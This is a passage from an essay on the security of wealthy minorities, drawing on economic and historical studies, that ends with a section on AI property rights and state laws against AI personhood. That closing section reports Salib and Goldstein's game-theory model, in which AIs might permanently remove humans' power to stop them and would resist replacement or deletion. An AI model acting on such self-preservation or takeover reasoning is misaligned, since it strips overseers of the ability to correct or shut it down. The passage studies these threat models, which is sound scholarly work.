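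Economic recovery did not save Germany's Jews either. Unemployment fell from about six million in early 1933 to under half a million in 1938, while the government took away Jews' jobs, businesses and savings. Ordinary Germans were becoming better off than they had recently been, as Friedman's theory requires, but their government had already decided to persecute the Jews. Growth may make people less willing to join a mob, but it offers little protection against a government that can take a minority's property without a mob's help.

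## Does small size explain their security?

A mob or a government may ignore a minority that seems too small to matter. About one Indian in 21,000 is Parsi and about one American in 43 is Jewish, while the Lebanese have rarely made up more than 1% of the population of any West African country. Groups this small cannot win power, may not be worth robbing and do not compete with most people for work. But they also have few votes and few people to defend them.

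### Why a small group might seem harmless

In 1967, the sociologist Hubert Blalock published the classic theory of group threat, which holds that a majority becomes more hostile as a minority grows. According to Dollar's *Racial Threat Theory* (2014), Blalock distinguished economic threats to jobs and wages, political threats to the majority's power, and symbolic threats, as when people associate a minority with crime. He expected the majority to respond with harsher policing and punishment. If he was right, a tiny minority should attract little hostility.

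The evidence is mixed. *On the Relationship between Immigrant Group Size and Anti-Immigrant Prejudice* (Pottie-Sherman and Wilkes, 2017) collected 487 estimates from 55 studies. More than half showed no relationship between group size and prejudice, while some of the others linked larger groups to more prejudice and some to less. Dollar cites research finding that Hispanic defendants in American federal courts got harsher sentences where Hispanics were an extremely small share of the population. She also cites a study suggesting that a growing minority seems more threatening than a large but stable one. That fits Ivory Coast, where people became less welcoming to the Lebanese as refugees from Lebanon's civil war kept arriving.

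Blalock was also writing mainly about minorities poorer than the majority. He thought the political threat was greatest where the two groups were economically close, because money gives a minority more political influence. A rich minority might therefore alarm people who would hardly notice a poor one of the same size.

In *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004), the political scientist Daniel Posner gave a different reason why size matters. He compared the Chewas and Tumbukas, two peoples who each live on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi. The cultural differences between them are the same in both countries. In Malawi, each group is large enough to be a useful base for a politician, and the two are rivals. In Zambia, both are too small to be useful on their own, and they are allies.

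Posner's argument implies that nobody would build a party on Parsi or Lebanese votes, so other people have no such party to fear. This explains why small groups rarely become political rivals, but rivalry is only one of the reasons people attack them. A politician can also win the majority's votes by attacking a minority, even a tiny one.

### What each attacker could gain

In Bramoullé and Morault's scapegoating model, each member of the majority gains an equal share of what the minority has left after tax. The minority's headcount matters only if it changes that total. Here is an example with a majority of 10 million people.

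| People in the minority | Average wealth | Total wealth | Share for each member of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $0.5 billion | $50 |
| 100,000 | $50,000 | $5 billion | $500 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $5 billion | $500 |

The third minority is a tenth the size of the second but just as tempting to rob, because its members are ten times richer.

Some minorities have been small but still very tempting targets. Before the expulsion of 1972, Uganda's Asians were about 1 per cent of the population and earned a fifth of the national income, according to *Expulsion of Asians from Uganda*. Redistributing that income without loss would have raised everyone else's by a quarter. The same calculation for American Jews gives a rise of about 5 per cent, assuming they earn twice the national average. For India's Parsis, it gives only half of one per cent, even assuming they earn a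 hundred times the national average. So the Parsis' small numbers do make their wealth trivial to the Indian majority as a whole.

Looters and officials do not share what they take with the whole majority, though. Uganda's government reallocated 5,655 firms, ranches, farms and estates, or about one for every 1,800 Ugandans. Most people got none, but anyone who received a business could do very well. A few hundred rioters or a few thousand army officers can profit from robbing a minority whose wealth, split across the whole nation, would give each person almost nothing. Small size therefore protects a minority better against a popular demand for redistribution than against a mob or a corrupt government.

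### Competition in a few trades

Most people never compete with a small minority for work. In Kenya's modern economy in 1968, unskilled labourers made up 55 per cent of African employees but only 1.3 per cent of Asian employees (Tandon and Raphael, *The new position of East Africa's Asians*, 1984). Most Africans worked outside this economy, on small farms.

Africans who did compete with Asians could still cause them great trouble. In 1959 the businessman Augustine Kamya led a boycott of Asian traders in Uganda. During the seven months it lasted, African traders took over small trading centres and transport services from Asians. Few other Africans gained. About 10,000 African workers, who had eagerly joined the accompanying riots, lost their jobs, and peasants who broke the boycott had their farms burnt. Tandon and Raphael mention a similar theory about Indonesia, that riots against the Chinese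 began only after 1900 because local traders who wanted their business emerged only then.

A minority's share of a particular trade may matter more than its share of the population. Jews were under 4 per cent of Americans in the 1920s, but Harvard began to restrict their admission when they were a quarter of its first-year students.

### How small numbers leave a group exposed

A small minority cannot outvote its enemies. Dollar cites research suggesting that American minorities begin to influence decisions about policing when they reach 25 to 30 per cent of the population. None of the three groups is close to that share nationally. Small groups also find it hard to defend themselves, although Bombay's Parsis partly made up for their small numbers with guns.

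Each member of a small group may also face more danger. The criminologist Steven Messner and his co-authors found lower rates of anti-black hate crime in American counties with a larger black share of the population, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile *Steven Messner*. Cikara, Fouka and Tabellini's *Hate crime towards minoritized groups increases as they increase in sized-based rank* (2022) found that larger minorities suffered more hate crimes, which seems to be the opposite result.

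The two studies' results may differ partly because of how they counted. Cikara and colleagues divided the crimes by everyone in the county, while Messner's team allowed for how often members of the two groups would meet. Suppose a minority of 10,000 in one county suffers 5 hate crimes a year, and a minority of 100,000 in another county with the same total population suffers 20. The second county has four times as many crimes, but each member of its minority faces less than half the risk.

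The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai went further, arguing in *Fear of Small Numbers* (2006) that a minority can provoke rage because it is small. In his account, nationalists imagine the nation as one people, and even a tiny minority reminds them that it is not. Feminism in India's *Book Review* summarises the paradox as a majority that feels more incomplete and uncertain the more it outnumbers everyone else. German Jews, who were less than 1 per cent of the population in 1933, fit this argument well.

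The Parsis do not fit Appadurai's argument. They are a far smaller fraction of India than Jews were of Germany, yet the Indian government pays for fertility treatment to increase their numbers. Hindu nationalists have directed most of their anger at the much larger Muslim minority, which many of them associate with Pakistan. A minority's size seems to matter less than what people believe it represents. The argument is also hard to test, because it gives no way to predict which small minorities will provoke rage.

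### Population shares of safe and unsafe minorities

If small size protected minorities, the safest groups should be the smallest. The shares below are approximate, especially for the Lebanese.

| Group | Share of population | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Parsis in India, 2011 | 0.005% | Secure |
| Lebanese in Senegal, 2006 | 0.1–0.3% | Possibly secure |
| Jews in Germany, 1933 | 0.8% | Robbed, driven out or murdered |
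| Asians in Uganda, 1969 | 0.8% | Expelled in 1972 |
| Lebanese in Ivory Coast, late 1980s | 0.8–0.9% | Attacked in 2004 and 2011 |
| Chinese in the Philippines, about 2000 | 1% | Frequent kidnappings |
| Sikhs in India, 1981 | 2% | Massacred in 1984 |
| Jews in the United States, 2020 | 2.3% | Secure from the state, some private attacks |
| Chinese in Indonesia, about 2000 | 3% | Attacked in 1998 |
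| Chinese in Thailand, recent | 10% or more | Secure |

Between 0.8 and 3 per cent of the population, there is no clear link between a minority's size and its security. American Jews are a larger share of their country's population than Jews were in Germany or Asians were in Uganda, and Thailand's Chinese are a larger share than Indonesia's. Only the Parsis are so much smaller than the other groups that their size might have affected their security.

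The national figure is misleading even for the Parsis. They made up roughly 5% of Bombay's population during the riots of 1874 and 1921, and make up well under 1% today. The attacks stopped after 1921, while the community was still growing, so shrinkage cannot explain why the peace began, though the Parsis' falling share of the city's population may have made them less conspicuous.

Attackers also decide for themselves which group a person belongs to. Parsis made up less than 0.1% of Zanzibar's population, but the revolutionary government treated them like other Asians. Uganda's Asians included Hindus, Muslims, Sikhs and Catholic Goans, who rarely married one another, but Amin expelled them all.

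### Uganda and Kenya

Comparing Uganda and Kenya helps test whether size matters, because their Asian minorities had much the same origins. Britain brought 32,000 Indian workers to East Africa in the 1890s to build a railway. About a quarter of them stayed, and traders followed, mostly from Gujarat. In both countries Asians came to dominate shopkeeping and skilled work, while colonial rules made it hard for Africans to borrow money or enter business.

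Kenya had 176,613 Asians in 1962, about 2 per cent of its population, while Uganda had 77,400 in 1961, just over 1 per cent. If small size were a strong protection, Uganda's Asians should have been safer than Kenya's.

After independence, Kenya and Uganda both tried to transfer trade and jobs to Africans. Kenya passed laws in 1967 that required non-citizens to have work permits and limited where they could trade and what they could sell. Uganda copied these laws in 1969 and extended the permit requirement to every occupation. Both governments also delayed applications for citizenship, and about 12,000 were waiting in Uganda when Amin took power in January 1971. That October he ordered a count of Uganda's Asians and made them put their thumbprints on the forms, as colonial officials had once required of Africans. He announced their expulsion ten months later. Estimates of the number of Asians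 then in Uganda range from 50,000 in Tandon and Raphael to 76,000 in The Economist's *From Kampala to the Cabinet Room*.

Kenya never ordered a mass expulsion, but many of its Asians left. In the first two months of 1968, 12,800 Asians, mostly from Kenya, reached Britain before a new law restricted their entry. By 1980 Kenya had at most about 79,000 Asians, less than half the number in 1962. Emigrants could at first take only £2,500 with them and had to move the rest of their money in yearly instalments. These limits were severe, but mild compared with Amin's terms.

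Politics explains the difference between the two countries better than size does. Kenya's government wanted to create a class of African capitalists, and wealthy Asians went into business with politicians and senior officials. Small Asian shopkeepers bore most of the pressure. Tandon and Raphael thought the African partners might eventually push the Asians out, but this did not happen widely. In Uganda, a soldier seized power and made expelling the Asians a popular cause.

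Neighbouring Zambia and Malawi are further evidence against small size as the explanation. Each had only about 11,000 Asians, around 0.3 per cent of the population, but Tandon and Raphael judged both countries tougher on Asians than the East African states. Their comparison is plausible for Kenya, but it can hardly be true for Uganda under Amin. Zambia banned non-citizens from trading in the countryside and then in towns. Malawi deported non-citizens on slight pretexts and confiscated their property.

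Tandon and Raphael also asked why Asians could not become one more East African tribe, since nobody expected the Luo or the Kikuyu to merge with other Africans. Kenya did something like this on 21 July 2017, when President Uhuru Kenyatta declared Kenyans of Asian heritage the country's 44th tribe in *Presidential Proclamation* (2017). Critics called it electioneering, since Kenya was to vote the following month, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Kenya's Indian community now recognized as local tribe* (2017).

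The recognition came far too late to explain why Asians had been able to stay, and it may not have changed attitudes much. The Daily Monitor's *The Indian success story in Uganda and East Africa* describes hostility to Indians as still "fairly palpable" in Kenya but much weaker in Uganda, where many Asians returned in the 1980s and 1990s. The newspaper is Ugandan, so its comparison may be slightly biased in Uganda's favor.

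### Living among other minorities

A small group might be safer if its neighbours are minorities too. In *Protectors of Pluralism* (2019), Robert Braun found evidence for this in the German-occupied Netherlands. He begins with two neighbouring textile towns. In Almelo, where Catholics were a minority, two chaplains hid Jews in their church and then in parishioners' homes. No successful Catholic network emerged in Borne, where Catholics were the majority. About 42 per cent of Almelo's Jews survived, compared with 22 per cent in Borne.

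Braun used German records of 123,000 Dutch and 52,000 Belgian Jews to map who escaped deportation. Jews were more likely to escape if they lived near a minority church, whether Catholic in a Protestant area or Protestant in a Catholic one, so doctrine cannot explain the pattern. *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide* (Braun 2016) reports the same link among places within a single municipality, which is evidence against the explanation that more tolerant towns had both more religious minorities and more rescuers.

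He offers two reasons. Leaders of a minority church depend on other people's tolerance, so they sympathise more readily with another threatened group. Their congregations are also close-knit and somewhat isolated, which makes it easier to choose trustworthy helpers and keep a secret.

The protection had severe limits. Tammes (2020), in a review of Braun's *Protectors of Pluralism*, points out that about 73 per cent of Dutch Jews died even though the country had many local religious minorities. Amsterdam, where more than half of them lived, had Catholics, several kinds of Protestant and people with no religion, yet only about a quarter of its Jews survived. Tammes adds that Braun left out local factors such as when deportations began and the share of policemen who collaborated. Minorities also do not always sympathise with one another. Carter-Chand (2021) notes in her *Review of Robert Braun,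 Protectors of Pluralism* that most Christian minorities in Nazi Germany responded to their own vulnerability by siding with the state.

Larger minorities can also protect a small one by attracting hostility that might otherwise fall on it. Cikara and colleagues ranked the black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab populations of American counties by size between 1990 and 2010. When a group rose from fourth to first, white offenders committed more hate crimes against it than its growth alone would predict. The increase equalled about 60 per cent of the average rate. When a group dropped from first to second, hate crimes against it fell by as much as they rose when a group moved from second to first. This suggests that prejudiced people concentrate on whichever minority is most prominent locally. The study did not cover Jews, but larger minorities may have helped protect both American Jews and Parsis.

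Uganda has no ethnic majority, but this diversity did not protect its Asians. Amin could appeal to people of many tribes as Africans and treat the Asians as foreigners. The Lebanese in West Africa had the same problem. Parsis and American Jews were more secure because most of their neighbours came to see them as one of the nation's own communities. This acceptance probably protected them more than their small numbers did, but it did not guarantee safety. Mobs massacred Sikhs in India in 1984 even though they had been accepted in the same way.

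## Does being hard to replace explain their security?

Lebanese merchants have traded in West Africa for some 160 years, although West Africans never accepted most Lebanese as members of their nations. Perhaps West Africans needed the credit and goods that the Lebanese supplied, and so tolerated them. If so, a minority could be secure without being liked, as long as its neighbours would lose by driving it out.

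The economist Saumitra Jha has developed this idea into a theory to explain why some trading minorities lived in peace for centuries while others that were just as useful, such as the Chinese of Indonesia, suffered repeated attacks.

### When an attack pays

In *Trading for peace*, Jha (2018) imagines a town of locals and outsiders. Outsiders have better options if they leave, and locals are better at fighting. Every year, people decide whether to stay and what to produce. Each person then meets someone at random and can attack them. The winner takes the loser's profit, but both sides suffer some loss in any fight.

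Whether an attack is profitable depends on what happens after the victim leaves town. Suppose a local expects to gain 50 from robbing an outsider, after allowing for damage and the risk of losing. If the two sold the same goods, the local then earns 5 more every year because he has lost a competitor. He earns 5 less every year if the outsider supplied something he needed, such as access to foreign buyers. If δ is the weight he puts on next year's income compared with this year's, 5 a year forever is worth 5/(1 − δ) to him today.

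| Weight on next year's income (δ) | Value today of 5 a year | Net gain from attacking a supplier | Net gain from attacking a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | −50 | 150 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 25 | 25 | 75 |

A patient local leaves a useful outsider alone but has more reason than an impatient one to drive out a competitor. Political stability, which lets people plan ahead, can therefore make ethnic cleansing more tempting. The theory also explains why the victims tend to be outsiders. A weak local competitor is just as easy to rob, but he has nowhere to go, so robbing him doesn't end the competition.

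The example assumes the attacker personally loses 5 a year. In a town with many traders, one trader's departure costs each customer little, while the looter keeps everything he takes. Usefulness therefore protects a group better against a ruler, who loses tax on all its trade, than against a crowd.

### How the protection can fail

A useful minority is still in danger if others can seize or copy whatever makes it useful. Attackers can take land, machines and cash, and they can eventually learn most skills. A minority with a large trading network is safer, because nobody can steal its relationships and a rival would need years to build similar ones.

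Spain's Jews lost their protection when others acquired their skills. They were more literate than most Christians, and they served kings as lenders, tax collectors and administrators. King Juan I died in 1390 without an adult heir, and in June 1391 riots against Jews spread from Seville across the country, killing thousands. Many survivors converted to Christianity, some by force. The converts could do the same work, so the remaining Jews became easier to replace. Jha considers this one reason why Spain expelled them in 1492. He also cites research by Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali on Germany, where attacks on Jews increased in Protestant areas after the Reformation let Protestants lend at interest. Catholic areas, which still banned Christians from lending at interest, had less violence.

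Being hard to replace protects outsiders only if they can also leave. If no other country will admit them, a local can rob them this year and still buy from them next year. Becker and colleagues describe emigration as a safety valve that can prevent the worst outcomes, and they note that many Jews died in the Holocaust because other countries had refused them entry. But the threat to leave deters only someone who wants the minority to stay, and in the 1930s the Nazis wanted Jews to leave.

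A group that can't leave may still protect itself if nobody can easily supervise its work. After conquering Mexico in 1521, the Spanish wanted cochineal, a red dye made from an insect that small changes in the weather could kill. When Spanish plantations failed, the Indigenous workers blamed the weather, and the Spanish could not tell whether they were right, so they left production to Indigenous growers. Jha and Alberto Diaz-Cayeros found that by 1790, communities that made cochineal had populations 61 per cent larger than similar communities that did not.

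Finally, a small group that controls a valuable trade can become so rich that robbing it is worth the later loss. The danger is smaller if the group shares its gains through competition that lowers prices, joint businesses or gifts to the public. Paying a ruler for protection is a poor substitute, because ordinary people get nothing. The ruler also cannot tell whether a small payment means a bad year or a dishonest minority, so he may allow an occasional riot to remind the group what his protection is worth. Jha thinks this happened to the Chinese in Indonesia under Suharto and to Indians in Kenya under Moi.

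Malaysia tried a more public form of sharing after anti-Chinese riots in 1969. State enterprises acquired 30 per cent of the shares in companies not owned by Malays and held them in trust for Malays. Jha judges that this spread wealth fairly widely, but it also wrote the ethnic division into law.

### Riots in India's medieval ports

Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, tested the theory on Hindus and Muslims in South Asia. Muslims dominated shipping between India and the Middle East from about the eighth century to the seventeenth. The hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, brought together the world's largest textile market, which non-Muslims could not enter. Hindus could not seize or copy this advantage, and a mistreated Muslim trader could sail to another port. Any Muslim, including a recent convert, could join the trade, so competition passed some of the gains on to Hindus.

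European competition had ended Muslim dominance by about 1700, but Jha found that the old ports were still unusually peaceful much later. He used travellers' accounts and official records to identify 68 medieval ports, corresponding to 59 towns in 1901. Between 1850 and 1950, about 10 per cent of these towns had at least one Hindu–Muslim riot, compared with about 40 per cent of other towns. His main estimates cover 248 towns with complete records and adjust for geography and earlier history. In these estimates, medieval ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns. Between 1950 and 1995 they still had less than half as many. The old ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, and such towns usually have more violence.

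Muslim traders might have settled where people were already tolerant. To address this, Jha compared towns that became ports because of a natural inlet with similar towns that lacked one, since an inlet should not by itself make people tolerant. Medieval ships needed shelter from monsoon storms, so ports grew up at small inlets. Many of these inlets have since disappeared, so Jha worked out where they had been from ponds and streams near today's coast. He found that 81 per cent of the medieval ports had an inlet nearby. All 12 estimates suggest less rioting in the ports, but only two are statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

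Other comparisons support Jha's explanation. Medieval ports that had silted up and lost their shipping still had fewer riots, though there were only 13 of them. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 were no more peaceful than other towns. Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could copy the trade by carrying goods in short stages, were not especially peaceful either. Towns where Mughal rulers had set up mints had about twice as many riots as similar towns, and Jha thinks this is because Hindus and Muslims there competed for the rulers' patronage.

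Jha believes the peace outlasted the trade because people in the ports had built organisations and customs around it. In the port of Surat, the Bohras, a Muslim trading community, paid for clinics that also treated non-Bohras, and worked in occupations that many Hindus avoided. In 2007 one Bohra told Jha about trying to rent a flat in a mostly non-Muslim neighbourhood. People in the building first refused him because he was Muslim, then welcomed him when he said he was a Bohra.

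Surat was not always so peaceful. In December 1992, after Hindu activists demolished a mosque in the northern town of Ayodhya, rioters in Surat killed over 150 people in less than four days, according to official estimates in Manushi's *The Nightmare of Surat* (2022). Human Rights Watch's *India* documents attacks on Muslims there and the government's failure to prevent them. The Independent reported that local politicians had stirred up anti-Muslim feeling during a recession in diamonds and textiles, and that immigrants made up about 70 per cent of the city's population. Perhaps the old customs meant little to people who had just arrived. Jha's data run to 1995, so his averages already include such riots. He also found that medieval ports were 25 percentage points less likely than similar towns to have a riot during the 2002 violence in Gujarat.

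The study is about Muslims and Hindus, not a rich minority as such. Some port merchants were very rich, but in 2005 Muslims in districts with old ports owned about as much as their non-Muslim neighbours, so the results don't show that trade would protect a group much richer than everyone around it. Many old ports were also minor towns, where newspapers and officials missed riots. Jha therefore concentrated on well-documented towns and found that the ports' advantage was greatest in the larger ones, where riots are harder to miss.

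When Jha appeared on the podcast Rocking Our Priors, the interviewer doubted that economics matters so much, objecting that Hindu nationalist songs hardly mention economic competition and that Gujaratis, who live on a coast with many old ports, often hold strongly nationalist views. This is a good objection to any purely economic account of hatred, but people can dislike a group without attacking it.

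In published comments on Jha's theory, the economist Moritz Schularick worried that a peace in which each group keeps to its own trades limits people's opportunities and may keep prejudice alive by separating the groups.

Evidence from Africa suggests that the theory applies beyond India. *Breaking through the ethnic growth trap* (Jha, 2025) describes research by Eoin McGuirk and Nathan Nunn on herders who used to bring their animals to farmland after the harvest. The animals ate the stubble and manured the fields. Climate shocks now make some herders arrive before the harvest, and conflict has increased. The ethnic groups are the same, so the change in their economic relationship is a likely cause.

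### Parsi business and charity

Jha's theory fits the Parsis' early success well. The European companies needed brokers who knew local suppliers. In eastern India, the British kept most of the profit from opium by controlling its production. In the west, however, merchants could smuggle it out through ports beyond British control, so the British sold passes that let Indians export it through Bombay. Jha thinks this trade provided much of the early capital of the Parsis and of the Marwaris, another trading community.

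The Marwaris' success shows that Parsis were replaceable even then. By independence, other Indians also owned mills and banks, and the government could run an airline without the Tatas. Factories are also easy to seize. By Jha's first two tests, the Parsis should have been less safe after 1947 than in the eighteenth century, yet no one has attacked them as a group since independence.

Sharing is a more promising explanation. Jamsetjee Jejeebhoy, the opium merchant, helped pay for a hospital in Bombay that opened in 1845 and treated people of every religion. His wife, Avabai, paid for a causeway linking the island of Mahim to Bandra. Jamsetji Tata gave much of the money for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, and his sons left most of their wealth to charitable trusts. The Tata Trusts now own about two-thirds of Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata group, so most of its dividends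 go to charity. The trusts have paid for a cancer hospital and a school of social work. A government that seized Tata Sons would take money from causes that serve all Indians.

However, Jejeebhoy's hospital opened six years before the first of Bombay's anti-Parsi riots, so charity evidently did not stop angry crowds. It may have influenced politicians more by making Parsi wealth look like a national asset. The timing is at least consistent with this, since the largest Tata trusts date from 1919 and 1932. But by then Parsis also had political friends and a reputation for loyalty, and no evidence separates the effect of charity from the effects of these advantages. Some Parsi charity, such as community housing, also benefits only Parsis.

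### Lebanese credit and family ties abroad

The Lebanese fit the theory best, because both farmers and European firms needed them. But they also competed with African traders, such as Freetown's Creoles. Jha's model treats a group as either a supplier or a competitor, whereas the Lebanese were both. Their safety depended partly on whether their customers or their competitors had more influence over the government.

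After independence, the competitors gained influence. Nigeria and Ghana reserved small businesses for their own citizens, and these were the easiest for local people to take over. The Lebanese who moved into manufacturing were harder to replace. Jha's theory predicts this pattern, although governments may also have chosen small businesses because so many voters wanted them.

Relatives abroad and second passports made it easier for many Lebanese to leave, so a government that mistreated them could lose their business to a neighbouring country. That risk did not deter Busia or Rawlings from mistreating them in Ghana. The ability to leave has protected Lebanese lives better than Lebanese property, because a family can leave but cannot take its factory. It may also have increased suspicion of the Lebanese, since people who can easily leave look less committed to the country.

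The Lebanese seem to have done less than the Parsis to share their gains with the public. Many ran closed family firms and paid officials for protection. Ivory Coast's main Lebanese association came closer to what Jha recommends when it proposed a refund for cheated farmers.

### American Jews in a diverse economy

American Jews work in medicine, teaching, law, business and many other fields, and non-Jews could replace them in each, so others do not depend on them for any trade. Being spread across many fields also gives them some protection, because a government could not target them by taking over a single trade, as Nigeria took over small shops. It would have to write a law naming Jews. Germany did so, so being spread across many professions is not enough to keep a minority secure.

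Competition explains some of the earlier discrimination, such as Harvard's limits on Jewish students. After 1945, however, hostility declined even though Jews competed with Christians for more jobs and college places than before. One reason may be that colleges and companies were growing, so a Jew's success took fewer opportunities from others. Jha's theory is also about places where people can attack others at little risk. An American who attacked a Jew would probably have gone to prison, so he had little to gain from violence whether or not they competed.

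Charity does not explain the decline in hostility either. Between 1912 and 1932 Julius Rosenwald, the Jewish head of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, helped pay for nearly 5,000 schools for black children in the South. Antisemitism nevertheless grew during the 1930s.

### Useful minorities that rulers drove out

Uganda's Asians ran much of the country's trade when Idi Amin expelled them, and losing them badly damaged the economy. Jha suggests that Amin was thinking only of the short term because he faced invasion from Tanzania. The dates only partly support this, since Amin announced the expulsion in August 1972 and rebels based in Tanzania invaded that September, though he may have feared an attack earlier.

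Insecure rulers have good reason to ignore the future. If a ruler sees a one-in-five chance of losing power each year and cares only about money he will be there to collect, he will value a dollar of next year's income at no more than 80 cents today. In the earlier example, that makes attacking even a useful outsider profitable. Becker and colleagues add that a weak ruler may need to reward his supporters immediately. Amin could give Asian shops to soldiers at once, while the losses from running them badly would come later. A similar logic applied to peasants in the Russian Empire's pogroms, when turmoil made their future access to credit uncertain.

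A secure ruler can also drive out a useful minority. Louis XIV had been king of France for 42 years when he outlawed Protestant worship in 1685. He forbade the Huguenots, as French Protestants were called, to leave, which shows he knew that they included valuable merchants and craftsmen. Well over 100,000 left anyway, and many took their skills to countries that competed with France. Louis was secure enough to plan for the long term, but he cared more about religious unity than about the harm of losing them.

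Sharing wealth did not protect Uganda's Ismailis, a Muslim community of mostly South Asian origin. Amin expelled them along with the other Asians, although they had followed Jha's advice better than almost anyone. One Ismaili merchant, Taria Topan, founded Zanzibar's first hospital in the nineteenth century. Jha describes how Ismailis across East Africa later built schools and hospitals open to everyone and set up an organisation in 1963 to match them with non-Ismaili business partners. VoxDev's *Conflict resolution* adds that they have avoided high-level corruption for more than 160 years. Jha says researchers still need to measure how much this helped.

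Centuries of successful trade did not protect the Jews of Salonica, now Thessaloniki in Greece, from a conqueror who had no use for them. Many Jews settled in the city, then under Ottoman rule, after Spain expelled them. Their trading contacts in western Europe were hard to copy, and enough Jews settled there that they competed with one another. By 1913 the city had 61,439 Jews, and Jha treats their long peace there as one of the best examples of his theory. In 1943 the German occupiers deported nearly all of those who remained to Auschwitz.

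## Can AI systems hold property today, and should the law let them?

An AI system owns nothing, whereas even the Lebanese merchants of Liberia, who cannot buy land, own their stock and profits. An AI system can still control a good deal of money, because people can let it run their accounts and companies. Some scholars want the law to let AI systems own property, mainly because they think this would make people safer. Several American states have moved in the opposite direction.

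### What AI systems can control without owning

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026) that an AI system has no legal rights or duties and is the property of whoever created it. The owner may copy, alter or delete it. An AI cannot sue a customer who promises to pay it for work and then refuses, and if the customer does pay, the owner can take the money.

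A person can let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, control money through a bank account or digital wallet. The agent can then buy, sell and pay bills, but the money still belongs to the person.

AI systems have more scope to control property through companies. A corporation is not a human being, but it can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires corporate directors to be natural persons, which rules out AI systems. Other kinds of company have looser rules. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that govern themselves through software, and that many states let limited liability companies keep their owners' names private. They also cite the law professor Shawn Bayern, who has argued that existing law allows software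 to control a company.

An AI that controls wealth in this way depends entirely on its owners. Some Lebanese in Nigeria were in a similar position when they put their shares in the names of Nigerian partners and had to trust them, but an AI's owners can delete it as well as change the password.

### State laws against AI personhood

Legal personhood is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. Four American states have passed laws that deny it to AI, and others have considered doing so.

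| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies AI personhood | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies AI personhood | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the legal meaning of "person" | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny AI personhood | Passed the House in March 2026; died in the Senate in May |
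| Ohio | Would bar AI from owning or controlling property | In committee, with no vote by July 2026 |

*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, in The Regulatory Review, covers the first three laws but still listed Tennessee's bill as pending. According to FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, the bill passed the House 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6, and became law on 28 April 2026. The law covers AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine".

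Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 to 2. According to BillTrack50's *HB3546*, the bill was ready for a full Senate vote on 21 April but was dead by 14 May. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told a reporter that he would look for ways to revive some of his ideas on AI (HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

These measures are only partly about AI. Oklahoma's bill would also have denied personhood to animals and "environmental elements". Bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington copied a list of eleven things from Utah's law, including weather and astronomical objects. Washington's sponsor introduced his bill three months after voters in the city of Everett gave a river legal rights.

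Where the sponsors did have AI in mind, they worried mostly about blame. Maynard wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI" and argued that AI is a tool that "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). Tennessee's sponsors mentioned companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives (Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026).

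Ohio's bill goes furthest. Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the state legislature, that an AI could not own, control or hold title to any property, or serve as a director, officer or manager of a company. The bill would attribute any assets associated with an AI to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. These may be three different people, and Strohacker does not explain how to choose among them. The ban on controlling property might also apply to an agent that only manages its owner's account. Denying AI personhood, as the other states do, would not obviously have that effect.

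The bill also makes users and owners responsible for any harm an AI causes. It aims to outlaw the defence that Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes as "it wasn't me, the AI did it". A committee held three hearings on the bill, the last on 13 November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. The bill will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before the two-year session ends on 31 December 2026.

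Tony Rost, who wrote the article in The Regulatory Review, objects that these laws settle the question permanently while AI is still changing. He proposes that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. The laws are less permanent than he says, because a later legislature can repeal them. But repeal takes effort, and few politicians are likely to campaign for the property rights of machines.

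### Why trade might prevent a war

Salib and Goldstein consider what happens if companies build AI that outperforms people at most paid work and has goals people don't share. They don't argue that AI systems deserve property. They model the situation as a game between humans and AIs, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, while AIs attack by permanently removing humans' power to stop them.

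| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, even though both would do better if neither attacked. If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each.

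Present law makes humans more likely to attack an AI. If an AI shares 40 per cent of a company's goals, the company gains by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the police and courts would help. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore have to worry about everyone who might take the company's side. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects deletion.

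Humans and AIs could promise each other peace, but neither promise would be credible. A signed contract would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it if the AIs destroyed humanity, and the AIs would not exist to sue if humans destroyed them.

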